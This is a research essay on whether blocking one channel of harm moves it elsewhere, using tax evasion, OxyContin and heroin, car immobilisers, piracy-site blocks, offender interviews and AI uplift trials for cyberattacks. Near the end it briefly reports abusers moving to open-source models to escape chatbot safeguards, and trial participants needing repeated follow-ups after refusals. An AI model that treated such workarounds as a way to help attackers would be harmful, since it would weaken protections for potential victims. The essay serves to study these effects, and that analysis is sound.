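Among firms that were told the size of the discrepancy, those that raised their declared revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of it. In an earlier round, when the notices omitted the figure, firms raised it by only 36 cents. But the tax is on profit, and firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The notices brought in about $2 million of extra tax. If the amending firms had left their costs unchanged, they would have owed around $23 million.

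Costs were easy to falsify because reports from suppliers could prove only that a firm had spent at least a certain amount. Many purchases never appeared in these reports, so the authority could not use them to show that a firm had spent no more. To reject a false cost, the authority had to carry out a full audit, which was the expense that the automatic checks were meant to avoid.

The displacement share would be 0.96 if all the added costs were false, but some may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of all returns declared lower costs than other sources reported, perhaps because firms wanted to look small. Suppose a firm had hidden 100 of sales and 70 of genuine costs, concealing 30 of profit. After the notice it declares the sales and claims 96 of costs. It still conceals 26 of profit, so the displacement share is 26/30, or 0.87. If all 96 were genuine, the share would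 be zero, because the firm would be declaring its profit correctly.

Most firms were probably not just correcting honest mistakes. Of those that raised their revenue, 38% had originally declared none. The profit rate on the business they added was unrelated to the rate they had declared before, and the item they increased most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to check. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably fake. They measure the offset in declared figures very well, but not the share of evasion that came back.

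### OxyContin and heroin

Many people in the United States used OxyContin, a brand of the prescription opioid painkiller oxycodone, without medical need. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the original pill with a version that was harder to misuse. By 2014 the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin had fallen by about 40%. Over the same four years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

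The new pill arrived in every state at once, so no state could serve as an untreated comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by their earlier rates of misuse. Between 2004 and 2009, these ranged from 0.26% of people in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Before the change, heroin death rates had similar levels and trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states. Afterwards, they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. In the main linear models, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, depending on which other factors the model included.

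Alpert and colleagues calculate that the new pill may explain as much as 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure requires more than a comparison between states, which can show why heroin deaths rose more in Rhode Island than in Illinois, but not why they rose in both. To get a national total, Alpert and colleagues have to assume that the pill would have had no effect in a state with no earlier misuse, and that the relationship between earlier misuse and the rise in heroin deaths holds all the way down to zero misuse.

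The results are also difficult to convert into a displacement share, because the deaths prevented are much harder to detect than the deaths added. Most of the linear estimates suggest that deaths from prescription opioids fell, but they are too noisy to rule out no change. Alpert and colleagues found no net effect on total overdose deaths, which is consistent with a share of about 1 when measured in deaths.

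The share could be much lower if measured in people rather than deaths, since heroin is more lethal. In a survey of people in drug treatment that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third had moved to heroin. Only 3% had stopped using drugs. Lighter users probably found it easier to stop, or at least to avoid heroin, but few of them would appear in a treatment survey. Still, many more people seem to have moved to heroin than died from it. By 2012, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 51 more admissions for heroin treatment per 100,000 people, compared with 1.7 more deaths.

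*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) uses monthly data to date the change more precisely. Heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, a month after the old pill was withdrawn. The legal supply of seven other opioids showed no significant downward turn at that time, which makes a general change in prescribing a less likely explanation.

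They then divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone supply per person and the heroin death rate, their proxy for how easy it was to get heroin, had been above or below the median in 2008 and 2009. In states high on both measures, heroin deaths rose fast enough to double the earlier rate in about a year and a half. Combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids grew more slowly after the change in the other three groups, but not in this one, where growth may have sped up slightly. Among states with a high oxycodone supply, the difference between those with more and less heroin was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

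This is probably the best evidence in the three cases that the switching cost affects displacement. The same pill disappeared from all the states, and results were worse in those where heroin was easier to find. But this finding fits badly with the abstract's claim that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented. Evans and colleagues could not reject one-for-one replacement in the national data, which is a weaker result. Their state groups suggest that replacement was incomplete where heroin was scarce.

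Researchers dispute how much of the heroin epidemic the new pill caused. According to Alpert and colleagues, a 2016 review by Compton and colleagues argues that heroin use was already rising before 2010, so neither the new pill nor other policies can be the main cause. Alpert and colleagues reply that the earlier rise was slight and does not explain the sudden acceleration in 2010. States were also introducing other opioid controls at the time, and Florida was closing clinics that prescribed opioids too freely. Alpert and colleagues find similar results when they exclude Florida and account for prescription monitoring. Misuse of OxyContin also predicts the later growth in heroin deaths, whereas misuse of painkillers in general does not. It is therefore hard to believe that the pill had no effect, though the 80% figure is much less certain.

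Researchers also disagree about which drugs to count as substitutes. Evans and colleagues measured the supply of all oxycodone, but only OxyContin had been reformulated, and someone who gave it up could have switched to another oxycodone product. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* re-examines the episode using different definitions of markets and substitutes.

The main estimates of deaths stop in 2012 or 2013, so they may miss slower effects. A pill that is harder to misuse might lead fewer people to become dependent, but that benefit would take years to appear. It might also expand the illegal market, which would make the later displacement larger than the early studies found. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, treat the move to heroin as a short-term transition and examine what followed. Overdose deaths continued to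 rise, but the rise alone does not show how many of the later deaths the new pill caused.

### Which costs were low

None of these studies measured the full switching cost. Yang argues that the Philippine zones were expensive to enter, because an importer had to establish a presence there or find a licensed firm willing to help. Importers already using the zones probably had low running costs and little risk of detection, since customs officers had little reason to examine goods that owed no duty. Yang inferred this from the rules and had no data on what importers paid. The destination of the displaced goods gives his argument some support. Importers made little use of parcels worth less than $500, which needed hardly any set-up but would have been costly to pack and ship.

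Firms in Ecuador could switch easily, mainly because they faced little risk of detection. Switching also took little time or money, because a firm could amend its return without sending any supporting documents. Carrillo and colleagues base these conclusions on the filing rules and on conversations with tax officials, who described audits as slow and expensive. They did not estimate how likely a firm was to be caught inventing costs.

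Heroin is the only substitute with a measured price. Evans and colleagues report that, adjusted for inflation, a pure gram cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012. They also describe dealers who delivered to suburbs and rural areas, which would have made the drug quicker and easier to find. But they inferred differences in access between states from earlier heroin deaths, which also depend on how many people were already using heroin and how dangerous the local supply was.

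The other parts of the switching cost were not low, because heroin was illegal and more likely to kill. Most people who misused painkillers never took it. In a national survey taken after the new pill arrived, fewer than 1% of people who had used painkillers recreationally in the past year said they had ever tried heroin, though people under-report heroin use. Those who did switch may have accepted the danger because dependence made quitting even harder than switching. If so, the displacement share was high partly because quitting was hard, not only because a cheap substitute was available.

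## Natural experiments in which much of the harm did not come back

Philippine importers, Ecuadorian firms and people dependent on OxyContin could turn to a substitute that was already available. Other blocks left people with worse alternatives, or removed the good ones too. Total harm tended to fall after these blocks, but it is harder than it looks to work out how much was displaced and which switching cost prevented the rest.

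### Immobilisers and older cars

An electronic engine immobiliser prevents a car from starting without its key, so a thief can no longer drive it away by bypassing the ignition. In 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring the device in all new cars from October 1998. Manufacturers began fitting it early, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimates that the device reduced car theft in the Netherlands by 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars.

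A working-paper version, *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013), gives somewhat different estimates and sets out the method. It follows thefts of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. The immobiliser became standard in different models in different years, so the researchers could compare cars with and without it while controlling for car age, model and calendar year. Whether a car had an immobiliser depended on when it was built, not on how often thieves targeted it. The researchers have to assume that no other security feature spread equally suddenly, which is plausible because British figures show that central locking and alarms spread much more slowly.

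The working paper reports that the device reduced the risk of theft by 72%, that theft of unprotected cars rose by 26% once protected ones were on the market, and that the net reduction was 46%. The 72% exaggerates the protection because it compares protected cars with unprotected ones that were absorbing displaced thefts. In the regression, the 46% is the fall for protected cars relative to unprotected cars before the change. It would equal the fall in all car theft only once no unprotected cars were left. The paper also treats logarithmic coefficients as percentages. Converted exactly, they imply that thefts fell by about 37% for protected cars and rose by about 30% for unprotected ones.

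The displacement share therefore depends on how many unprotected cars are left. Suppose that without the device, protected and unprotected cars would each have had 100 thefts. The device prevents 37 thefts of protected cars and adds 30 thefts of unprotected ones, so the share is 0.8. Some years later, many unprotected cars have been scrapped, and without the device protected cars would have had 160 of the 200 thefts. The device now prevents 59 thefts and adds 12, so the share is 0.2. This assumes that the rise in thefts of unprotected cars stays at 30%. That estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no rise to a rise of about two-thirds.

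Other evidence also suggests that displacement was high at first and then faded. Russell Webster, summarising a British Home Office study that compared countries, reports that immobilisers had a limited effect while thieves could switch to older cars, and that theft fell sharply once most cars had the device. An earlier rule, which required steering-column locks on new cars in England from 1971, shows how high displacement can be at first. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a chapter of a crime-prevention textbook, gives London figures for 1969 and 1973. Thefts of new cars fell from 192 to 47, thefts of older cars rose from 725 to 871, and the total went from 917 to 918. Taken at face value, these figures give a displacement share of 1, although there was no comparison group.

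Thieves needed no new skill to steal an older car, but to steal a protected one they had to get hold of the key or carry the car away on a truck, both of which took more time and effort and involved more risk. They took about ten years to find a way to defeat the device itself, and doing so required preparation and technical knowledge. Theft rates stayed roughly level for cars built in the ten years after the device became standard, so van Ours and Vollaard infer that few thieves changed their methods, though they had no data on how each car was stolen.

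The device reduced thefts of cheap cars the most. Converted in the same way, the estimates imply that thefts fell by about half in the two cheapest market segments, by just over a quarter in the middle two, and by 15% for executive cars, though that last estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Police investigators said that joyriders and people stranded after a night out take cheap cars and give up easily, while professionals steal expensive cars and can learn or pay for another method. That would explain the pattern, and on that account the joyriders faced a capability gap while the professionals faced only a switching cost. But an expensive car is also worth more trouble to steal, so the pattern could reflect the reward as much as the thief's skill.

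None of this rules out a switch to other crimes. A large shift to motorcycle theft is unlikely, since it had been falling since at least 1995, but the researchers did not investigate further.

### One piracy site, then nineteen, then fifty-three

With cars, the easy substitutes disappeared gradually as owners scrapped them. British courts removed film pirates' substitutes in batches. In 2012 they ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular piracy site at the time. They added 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The films stayed online, so the blocks only made them harder to reach.

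Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used browsing records from a company that tracks paid volunteers. Because everyone faced the same blocks, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users for three months before and after each block. Substitutes for the blocked sites included torrent sites, which let users download files from one another, and cyberlockers, which store the files.

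| Block | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid legal sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, 1 site | Down 80–95% | Torrent sites up, cyberlockers unclear | No lasting rise |
| 2013, 19 sites | Down 80–90% | Cyberlockers down, no fall for torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 2014, 53 sites | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

After the first block, some users also turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around the block by making a user appear to be in another country. VPN use rose again in 2013, but the 2014 result was inconclusive.

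Danaher and colleagues conclude that closing one site only moves piracy elsewhere, while closing many at once reduces it. Their visit counts make the first claim less certain. After The Pirate Bay was blocked, its heaviest users went from 231 visits a month to 12. They made 103 visits a month to other torrent sites, compared with the 62 or so that the regression implies they would have made without the block. They therefore replaced about 41 of the 219 lost visits, a displacement share of about 0.2. The true share may well be higher, because a single visit can include many downloads, some users may have found copies of the site at addresses the researchers did not track, and people selected for unusually heavy use in one quarter tend to use less in the next even without a block. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with full displacement.

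The same tendency could make the later blocks look more successful than they were. In 2014, visits to unblocked piracy sites fell most among heavy users, but those visits had already been gradually declining in that group. Danaher and colleagues therefore make no claim about the size of this effect. Smith was less cautious in an earlier summary of the 2014 results, in *Website Blocking Revisited*, and put the fall in total piracy at 22% among affected users.

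Two explanations could account for the better results from the larger blocks. When many familiar sites are blocked at once, users have to spend time finding a new one, learning to use it and deciding whether it is safe. Alternatively, a large block may signal that the authorities have become serious about piracy. The researchers favour the first explanation because only cyberlocker visits fell in 2013, whereas a general fear of enforcement should have reduced visits to every kind of piracy site. Several of the blocked sites had been directories of links to cyberlockers, so blocking them made cyberlocker files harder to find but not torrents.

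This inference works by elimination, because nobody measured how long users spent searching. Legal alternatives were also improving, as Netflix had reached Britain only in January 2012. Someone who lost a favourite piracy site in late 2014 therefore had more reason to switch to a legal service than someone who lost one in spring 2012, even if searching was equally difficult. With only three blocks, each in a different year, the data cannot separate the effect of closing more sites from that of more appealing legal services.

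Three months is also a short time to test an effect that depends largely on the effort of searching. Users need to find and learn to trust a new site only once, so the effect might fade, as Danaher and colleagues acknowledge. Their research centre receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which has an interest in the results, though they report that it had no control over the work.

### The cost of rebuilding a supplier

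Users of an illegal market can also regain their channel if a supplier replaces it, but the replacement takes the supplier some effort to set up. Danaher and colleagues use this effort to explain why earlier studies of piracy disagreed. When the authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular German directory of links, new directories appeared and people did not buy more legal content. The films were still stored elsewhere, so a replacement needed only a new set of links.

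Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of mostly pirated material. Its closure destroyed the files and broke the links to them, so anyone hoping to replace it had to collect the material again. Danaher and Smith (2014) found that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5% after the closure.

The contrast fits the idea that high set-up costs for suppliers limit displacement. The evidence would be stronger if someone had measured the cost of replacement in either case. The two studies also covered different countries and measured different outcomes, so suppliers' costs are only one possible reason for the difference.

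### Domestic gas and suicide

From the late 1950s to the 1970s, non-toxic natural gas replaced the toxic gas made from coal in British homes. *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes an analysis by Clarke and Mayhew (1988), who found that the total number of suicides fell substantially from 1958 to 1977. If everyone who could no longer use gas had turned to another method, the change in gas supply should not have lowered the total. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that many people did not switch.

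The evidence is a national trend without an untreated comparison group. Other changes in those two decades could have lowered the suicide rate, or raised it and hidden part of the benefit. An earlier study of Birmingham attributed almost all of the fall in that city's rate to the change in the gas supply, which supports this explanation but is open to the same objection. National totals also cannot show what stopped people from switching.

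Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an opportunity reduces even suicide, it should reduce crime too, because the motives for crime are usually less deep-rooted. I would not rely much on this argument, since a deep motive need not last. Someone who survives a suicidal crisis may never have another, while a professional thief still needs an income next month.

### Measuring displacement to the next street

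Far more research exists on crime prevention in particular places, such as police patrols at crime hotspots or better locks on an estate. Evaluators usually count crimes in the treated area, in a surrounding area where displaced crime might turn up, and in a control area further away. In 2003 Bowers and Johnson combined these counts into a single measure, the weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = (N1/C1 − N0/C0) / (T1/C1 − T0/C0)

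T is the number of crimes in the treated area, N the number nearby and C the number in the control area. 0 marks the period before the measure and 1 the period after. Dividing by C removes any change that affected all three areas.

Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area and from 200 to 180 in the control area, but rise from 80 to 84 nearby. The ratio of treated-area to control-area burglaries falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a change of −0.167, and the ratio of nearby to control-area burglaries rises from 0.40 to 0.47, a change of +0.067. Dividing the nearby change by the treated change gives a quotient of −0.4. Burglary counts give the same displacement share. If the treated and nearby areas had followed the control area's 10% fall, they would have had 90 and 72 burglaries, so the measure prevented 30 in the treated area and displaced 12 to the nearby area, a share of 0.4.

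The quotient is the displacement share with its sign reversed. A value of −1 means full displacement. A positive value means that crime fell nearby as well, which is the diffusion of benefits described earlier. If burglaries nearby had dropped to 63, nine fewer than expected, the quotient would have been +0.3. The quotient is unreliable when crime in the treated area has hardly changed, because it divides by a number close to zero.

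Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Researchers had reported possible displacement in 26% of the cases where they looked for it and diffusion in 27%. In the only 13 studies with data suitable for the quotient, any displacement was partial, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement.

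Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. Bowers and colleagues (2011) pooled 16 evaluations of geographically focused policing and found diffusion of benefits at least as likely as displacement. Braga and colleagues (2012) found a small but statistically significant diffusion across 13 studies of hotspot policing, and Telep and colleagues (2014) found much the same when police worked across larger areas. Some evaluations appear in more than one review, so the agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it first appears.

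Together they are good evidence that crime does not usually just move to nearby streets. They are much weaker evidence about displacement in general, because most of the studies measured crime only in the surrounding area. Such studies would miss a burglar who drives across the city or switches to fraud. Of the examinations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed, only 5% tested for a shift to other times and 14% for a shift to other targets. Those tests found displacement in 36% and 33% of cases respectively, more often than the tests of neighbouring areas did. Researchers may have tested for these shifts mainly where they expected them, so the higher rates may not be typical.

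Leaving out changes of method is particularly serious here, because a person who loses one channel often needs a new method more than a new location. Guerette and Bowers found 49 examinations of this kind of displacement but judged the designs generally too weak to give a reliable estimate. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004) provide a better example in their study of gates that closed off access to the backs of houses. Burglars gradually began to enter more often through the front or by other routes, yet total burglaries fell substantially. A study that counted only burglaries in neighbouring streets would not have detected the change of method, and one with a short follow-up might not have either.

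### Costly switching or weak demand

A low displacement share can occur even when switching costs are low, perhaps because the people affected did not much want to do the harmful thing and a small inconvenience was enough to stop them. In the exponential model, a mean gain of 1,000 and a switching cost of 2,000 gave a share of 0.14. A mean gain of 250 and a switching cost of 500 give the same share, so outcome data alone cannot distinguish weak motivation from high switching costs.

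One way to separate the two explanations is to see what people do when they have an easy substitute. If demand is weak enough, they should ignore the substitute too. Dutch thieves appear to have stolen more unprotected cars, and British internet users visited other torrent sites more often after losing access to The Pirate Bay. Some people in both groups wanted to carry on and did so when switching was easy, which counts against weak demand as a complete explanation.

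But the people who switched may have been the keenest, so their behaviour is little evidence about those who stopped. Demand was probably weak for many of the visits to piracy sites. Danaher and colleagues report that in 2014 affected users made, on average, about five fewer visits a month to the blocked sites and only about 0.2 more to paid legal ones. DVDs, free legal channels or longer sessions elsewhere may account for some of the difference. It is also quite possible that people watched fewer films once films became less convenient to find. The steep fall in theft of cheap cars also has two possible explanations, since a joyrider may lack both the skill to steal a protected car and much desire to learn how.

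The gas case offers no comparable test, because national totals do not show how the same people would have responded to a closer substitute. In the place-based studies, low displacement might suggest weak demand, because walking to the next street costs little money and requires no new skill. But the switching cost could be higher than the distance suggests, because offenders may not know the next street well and it may have fewer suitable targets. Neither explanation accounts for a diffusion of benefits.

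Weak demand can make displacement more sensitive to a small saving, so it is not necessarily reassuring. Suppose a new source of help cuts the switching cost by 400 in both versions of the example. Where the mean gain is 1,000, the cost falls from 2,000 to 1,600 and the displacement share rises from 0.14 to 0.20. Where the mean gain is 250, the cost falls from 500 to 100 and the share rises to 0.67. People who would gain nothing from the substitute are an exception, because they would not switch even if the switching cost were zero.

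## Interviews with offenders and with specialists who fight abuse

Counts of thefts or deaths cannot show why one person switched and another gave up. Researchers can ask the people involved, but must then rely on their answers. In *Offender Decision-Making*, Rossmo (2017) reports a study he led with Lucia Summers, based on interviews with 200 adult offenders in Texas. All were in jail or on probation, and each had at least three convictions for burglary, robbery, shoplifting or car crime.

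### What repeat offenders said they would do

The interviewers gave each offender a list of 10 to 17 security measures, such as police patrols, cameras and steering locks, and asked whether each would affect a decision to offend. If it would, the offender chose between giving up and five ways of carrying on: another place, another target, another time, different tactics or another type of crime. The interviews produced 2,415 judgements.

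| Type of crime | Measures with an effect | Another place | Another target | Different tactics | Desist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft | 57% | 56% | 32% | 4% | 4% |
| Theft from cars | 57% | 56% | 26% | 4% | 8% |
| Home burglary | 55% | 41% | 44% | 3% | 8% |
| Business burglary | 54% | 52% | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Street robbery | 52% | 44% | 12% | 10% | 34% |
| Business robbery | 51% | 54% | 27% | 8% | 8% |
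| Shoplifting | 39% | 59% | 19% | 9% | 12% |
| All | 51% | 52% | 26% | 6% | 13% |

About half the measures had an effect. Of the responses to those measures, only 13% were to desist and 3% were to wait for a better time, while switching to a different type of crime rounded to 0%.

Nearly all the switching therefore meant doing the same thing somewhere else or to someone else. A guard or a camera protects one shop, and a shoplifter needs little new skill to try the next. The 87% who would carry on were mostly choosing easy substitutes, so the figure is poor evidence of what they would do if their method stopped working everywhere. The lack of changes in crime type fits Cornish and Clarke's view that offenders look for something similar, but a burglar who can walk to another street has little reason to consider fraud anyway.

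A second exercise more closely resembles closing a channel completely. The interviewers described a crime that some measure had prevented and asked the offender to choose from the same options. They then ruled out that choice and asked again until the offender gave up. On the first choice, offenders gave up in 14% of cases, went elsewhere in a third, persisted or changed tactics in 24%, and picked another target in 22%.

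The share of offenders who gave up rose quickly as their alternatives ran out. Rossmo's totals imply about 480 cases. In 93 of them, the offender first chose another place, then gave up when the interviewers ruled that out. In another 24, the offender first chose another target and gave up when that was ruled out. Together with the 14% who stopped immediately, at least 38% had given up by the time one alternative was ruled out. Even then, few offenders switched to another type of crime. These switches made up 4% of all choices and were usually to something less serious.

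### Why risk stopped people and effort moved them

In 126 of the 131 cases where offenders explained why they desisted, the reason was a higher risk of being arrested or identified. Extra effort or a smaller reward was more likely to make them switch. Consistent with this, they most often chose to go to another place, even though they rated that option as taking the most effort. Rossmo points out that many of them regarded crime as a job, in which hard work and repeated attempts were normal.

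The economic models put effort and risk on a single scale, so an equal increase in either should deter the same number of people. The interviews suggest that effort and risk can have different effects in practice, perhaps because offenders saw the added risk as much worse than the added effort. If so, a tool that lowers effort may not raise displacement as much as one that lowers risk. Taken literally, the figures imply that an assistant that removed all the extra effort but none of the risk would bring back at most 5 of the 131. One that made offenders harder to identify could bring back many more.

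There are several reasons not to take the figures too literally. Many of the measures on the list, including patrols, guards and cameras, work mainly by raising the risk of arrest, so it is unsurprising that people who gave up mentioned risk. Effort and risk are also hard to separate, since a lock that takes longer to defeat keeps the thief at the scene. In the exercise on car theft, kill switches, which disable the vehicle, led participants to give up 60% of the time, the same as security guards and almost the same as police patrols (63%).

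The choice of interviewees matters even more. People with three convictions for burglary usually know how to burgle, and anyone who gave up because burglary was too difficult would probably not be in the sample. Effort could therefore matter little to these offenders but a great deal to beginners, who are most likely to need an assistant's help.

Accumulated effort may also discourage experienced offenders. Some told Rossmo that constantly avoiding capture had worn them down. Summers and Rossmo (2019), in *Offender interviews*, report the same reaction among 137 chronic offenders who had encountered police patrols. At first they were more likely to move or wait than to desist, but repeated failures eventually wore down even the most persistent. Many of the 137 were probably also among the 200, so this is not independent confirmation. An assistant that made each new attempt less tiresome might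 keep such offenders going for longer.

Many interviewees, however, stole to pay for drugs or offended while under their influence, and these offenders accepted more risk and put in more effort. Motives could also vary within one person. Some mothers who shoplifted said they stole both necessities, such as nappies, and luxuries, and took greater risks for the necessities. Rossmo suggests that "need" sometimes describes the motive better than "reward". These accounts give some support to the financial version of the hydraulic view, although even drug users said certain measures made them stop or go elsewhere.

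### Reconciling the interviews with the area studies

Reviews of place-based crime prevention found that crime usually did not simply move nearby, whereas most of these offenders said they would move. Rossmo attributes this difference to the narrow scope of the area studies, which would usually miss an offender who moved several miles away or changed tactics. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that such studies may undercount displacement, but still considers it a much smaller problem than people used to believe.

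Undetected crime probably explains some of the disagreement, but the two kinds of study measure different things. Rossmo also objects that area studies examine overall crime patterns, while displacement is a change in an individual's behaviour. The displacement share, however, depends on the total number of crimes. Suppose a patrol stops 100 burglaries and 87 of the burglars decide to try elsewhere. If half of them find a suitable house, the share is about 0.44 rather than 0.87. Rossmo himself notes that many thieves work through a circuit of targets, so an effective preventive measure may reduce the number of thefts per day without making any thief stop.

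Offenders also risk nothing by telling an interviewer that they would go to another street, and some exaggerate. In the second exercise, the first question offered five ways of carrying on and one way of stopping, which may have encouraged people to think of ways to continue. The answers were clearly not random, because hardly anyone chose another type of crime, but random answers would have produced a desistance rate of 17%, close to the observed 14%. The interviewers also asked about real incidents, and Rossmo says those accounts showed a high probability of displacement too, but he gives no percentage.

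The sample probably makes switching look more common than it is among all offenders, since people with several convictions are presumably harder to discourage. This bias matters less for the displacement share, because prolific offenders also commit more of the crime. But the police had caught all of these people repeatedly, and more successful criminals might respond differently.

The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. Determined offenders usually try again, but they may succeed less often or do less damage.

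### Fraud run from scam compounds and call centres

Interviews about online fraud bear more directly on AI assistance. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance-baiting scams. In these scams, a worker builds an online relationship with the victim over weeks, and a senior colleague then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Most interviewees were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. Another 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

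From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. They had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models, because the syndicates feared government surveillance. The risk of detection thus influenced which tool they chose as well as whether to offend.

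None of the interviewees described a scam that software ran from start to finish. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% did scripted text conversation that a language model could plausibly take over, but insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The syndicates had their own AI specialists, so the obstacle to automation was mostly running cost and only slightly a capability gap. This obstacle is weak because the price of using a model can fall without the syndicates learning anything new.

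Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to speed up the shift to software, because software needs no dormitories or guards. This forecast of displacement is sensible, but they did not observe any raid having this effect. They also expect senior staff to keep control of the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums. Most of the interviewees did not choose the methods they used, so they are better witnesses to what happened in the compounds than to why managers chose those methods.

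The available testimony on technical support scams, in which callers pretend to fix a computer, comes from people who fight the scams. In *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 volunteers who pose as victims to waste scammers' time and collect evidence. Most said scammers changed phone numbers rapidly, and one said a number was often active for less than a day. Blocking individual numbers therefore seems to add little to scammers' running costs.

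The volunteers also described scammers moving to remote-access software that was harder for victims to remove. Scammers would want a better tool even if nobody had blocked the old one, so the switch may not be displacement. Volunteers speak only to scammers who still answer the phone, so they cannot know how many have given up.

### What trust and safety specialists said about AI

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for work against fraud, harassment and other abuse online. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 specialists from companies, universities and civil society. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism.

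Specialists in every field worried that AI made attacks easier. One scam expert expected people who had never committed fraud to try it because it had become so simple. In the harassment workshop, a participant recalled that faking an image used to require expertise, time and editing software. Another said that as commercial chatbots acquired more safeguards, abusers were "escalating to open source models", whose weights anyone can download and run. This remark directly describes displacement from one AI model to another, but it comes from only one person. The same participant thought that less organised abusers did not yet have the knowledge or money of the large groups but would eventually acquire them.

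These are informed opinions, and nobody in the workshops measured how many new attackers AI had brought in or how many of them would have managed without it. Specialists see the abuse that reaches them, so they miss people who tried and failed. The format may also have influenced the answers. The workshops took place in Google offices, four of the five researchers worked for Google, and participants heard a presentation on generative AI before discussing how attackers might use it. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge a possible framing effect and describe the results as a snapshot of a fast-changing field.

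*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which draws on evidence from cybercrime forums, found that coding assistants mainly made skilled users more productive and did little to help novices get started. It also argues that technical skill matters only marginally in modern cybercrime. If so, supplying more of it would not remove the main obstacle.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, found that users discussed AI mostly when talking about tools and techniques. Of more than 1,000 recorded events about carrying out a fraud and extracting the money, only 8 concerned AI. Fraudsters may use AI at those stages without mentioning it. But if the pattern reflects actual use, AI is reducing the skill and time fraudsters need to prepare more than it is reducing their risk of arrest when they move the money. The Texas interviews suggest that many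 experienced offenders stop because of that risk.

The specialists could still be right about other kinds of abuse. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate does much of the harm by producing the picture and has no money to collect. If that person was held back mainly by a lack of skill, software that supplies the skill removes the main obstacle.

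## Controlled trials of how far AI closes skill gaps

The specialists in the trust and safety workshops expected AI to bring in attackers who had previously lacked the skill. Researchers can test that expectation with an uplift trial, in which they recruit people who lack a skill, let a random half use AI, and give everyone the same demanding task. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their success rates is good evidence of what the AI contributed.

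These trials estimate how AI changes q, the fraction of people able to use a harder channel. In the simple model, the displacement share is proportional to q, so the ratio of success rates with and without AI matters more than the difference between them. An 18-percentage-point increase from 10% to 28% almost triples the share, while the same increase from 60% to 78% raises it by less than a third.

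No uplift trial measures displacement itself, because no participant lost a channel and had to choose between switching and stopping. The participants were volunteers who did not risk arrest, and the organisers usually supplied the necessary equipment. The trials also had time limits, and someone who fails in eight hours might succeed in a month.

### Cyberattacks with advice from a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a controlled trial of how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and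 the other half had no AI.

Few of the differences in completion were statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so q stayed close to zero for those chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that novices gain more. Their caution is justified, because if each of the four groups had 40 people and about half of them finished, the margin of error would be roughly 22 points on each gain and 31 on the difference between the gains.

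Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these results were also not statistically significant. They include only people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. AI may have enabled some weaker participants to finish who otherwise would not have, and their slow times would hide part of its effect on speed.

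Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave novices both basic skills and the motivation to continue. This kind of uplift makes it easier to start, so it would increase displaced attempts more than displaced completed harm.

Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore estimates the uplift from models with safeguards, and unrestricted models might have helped more.

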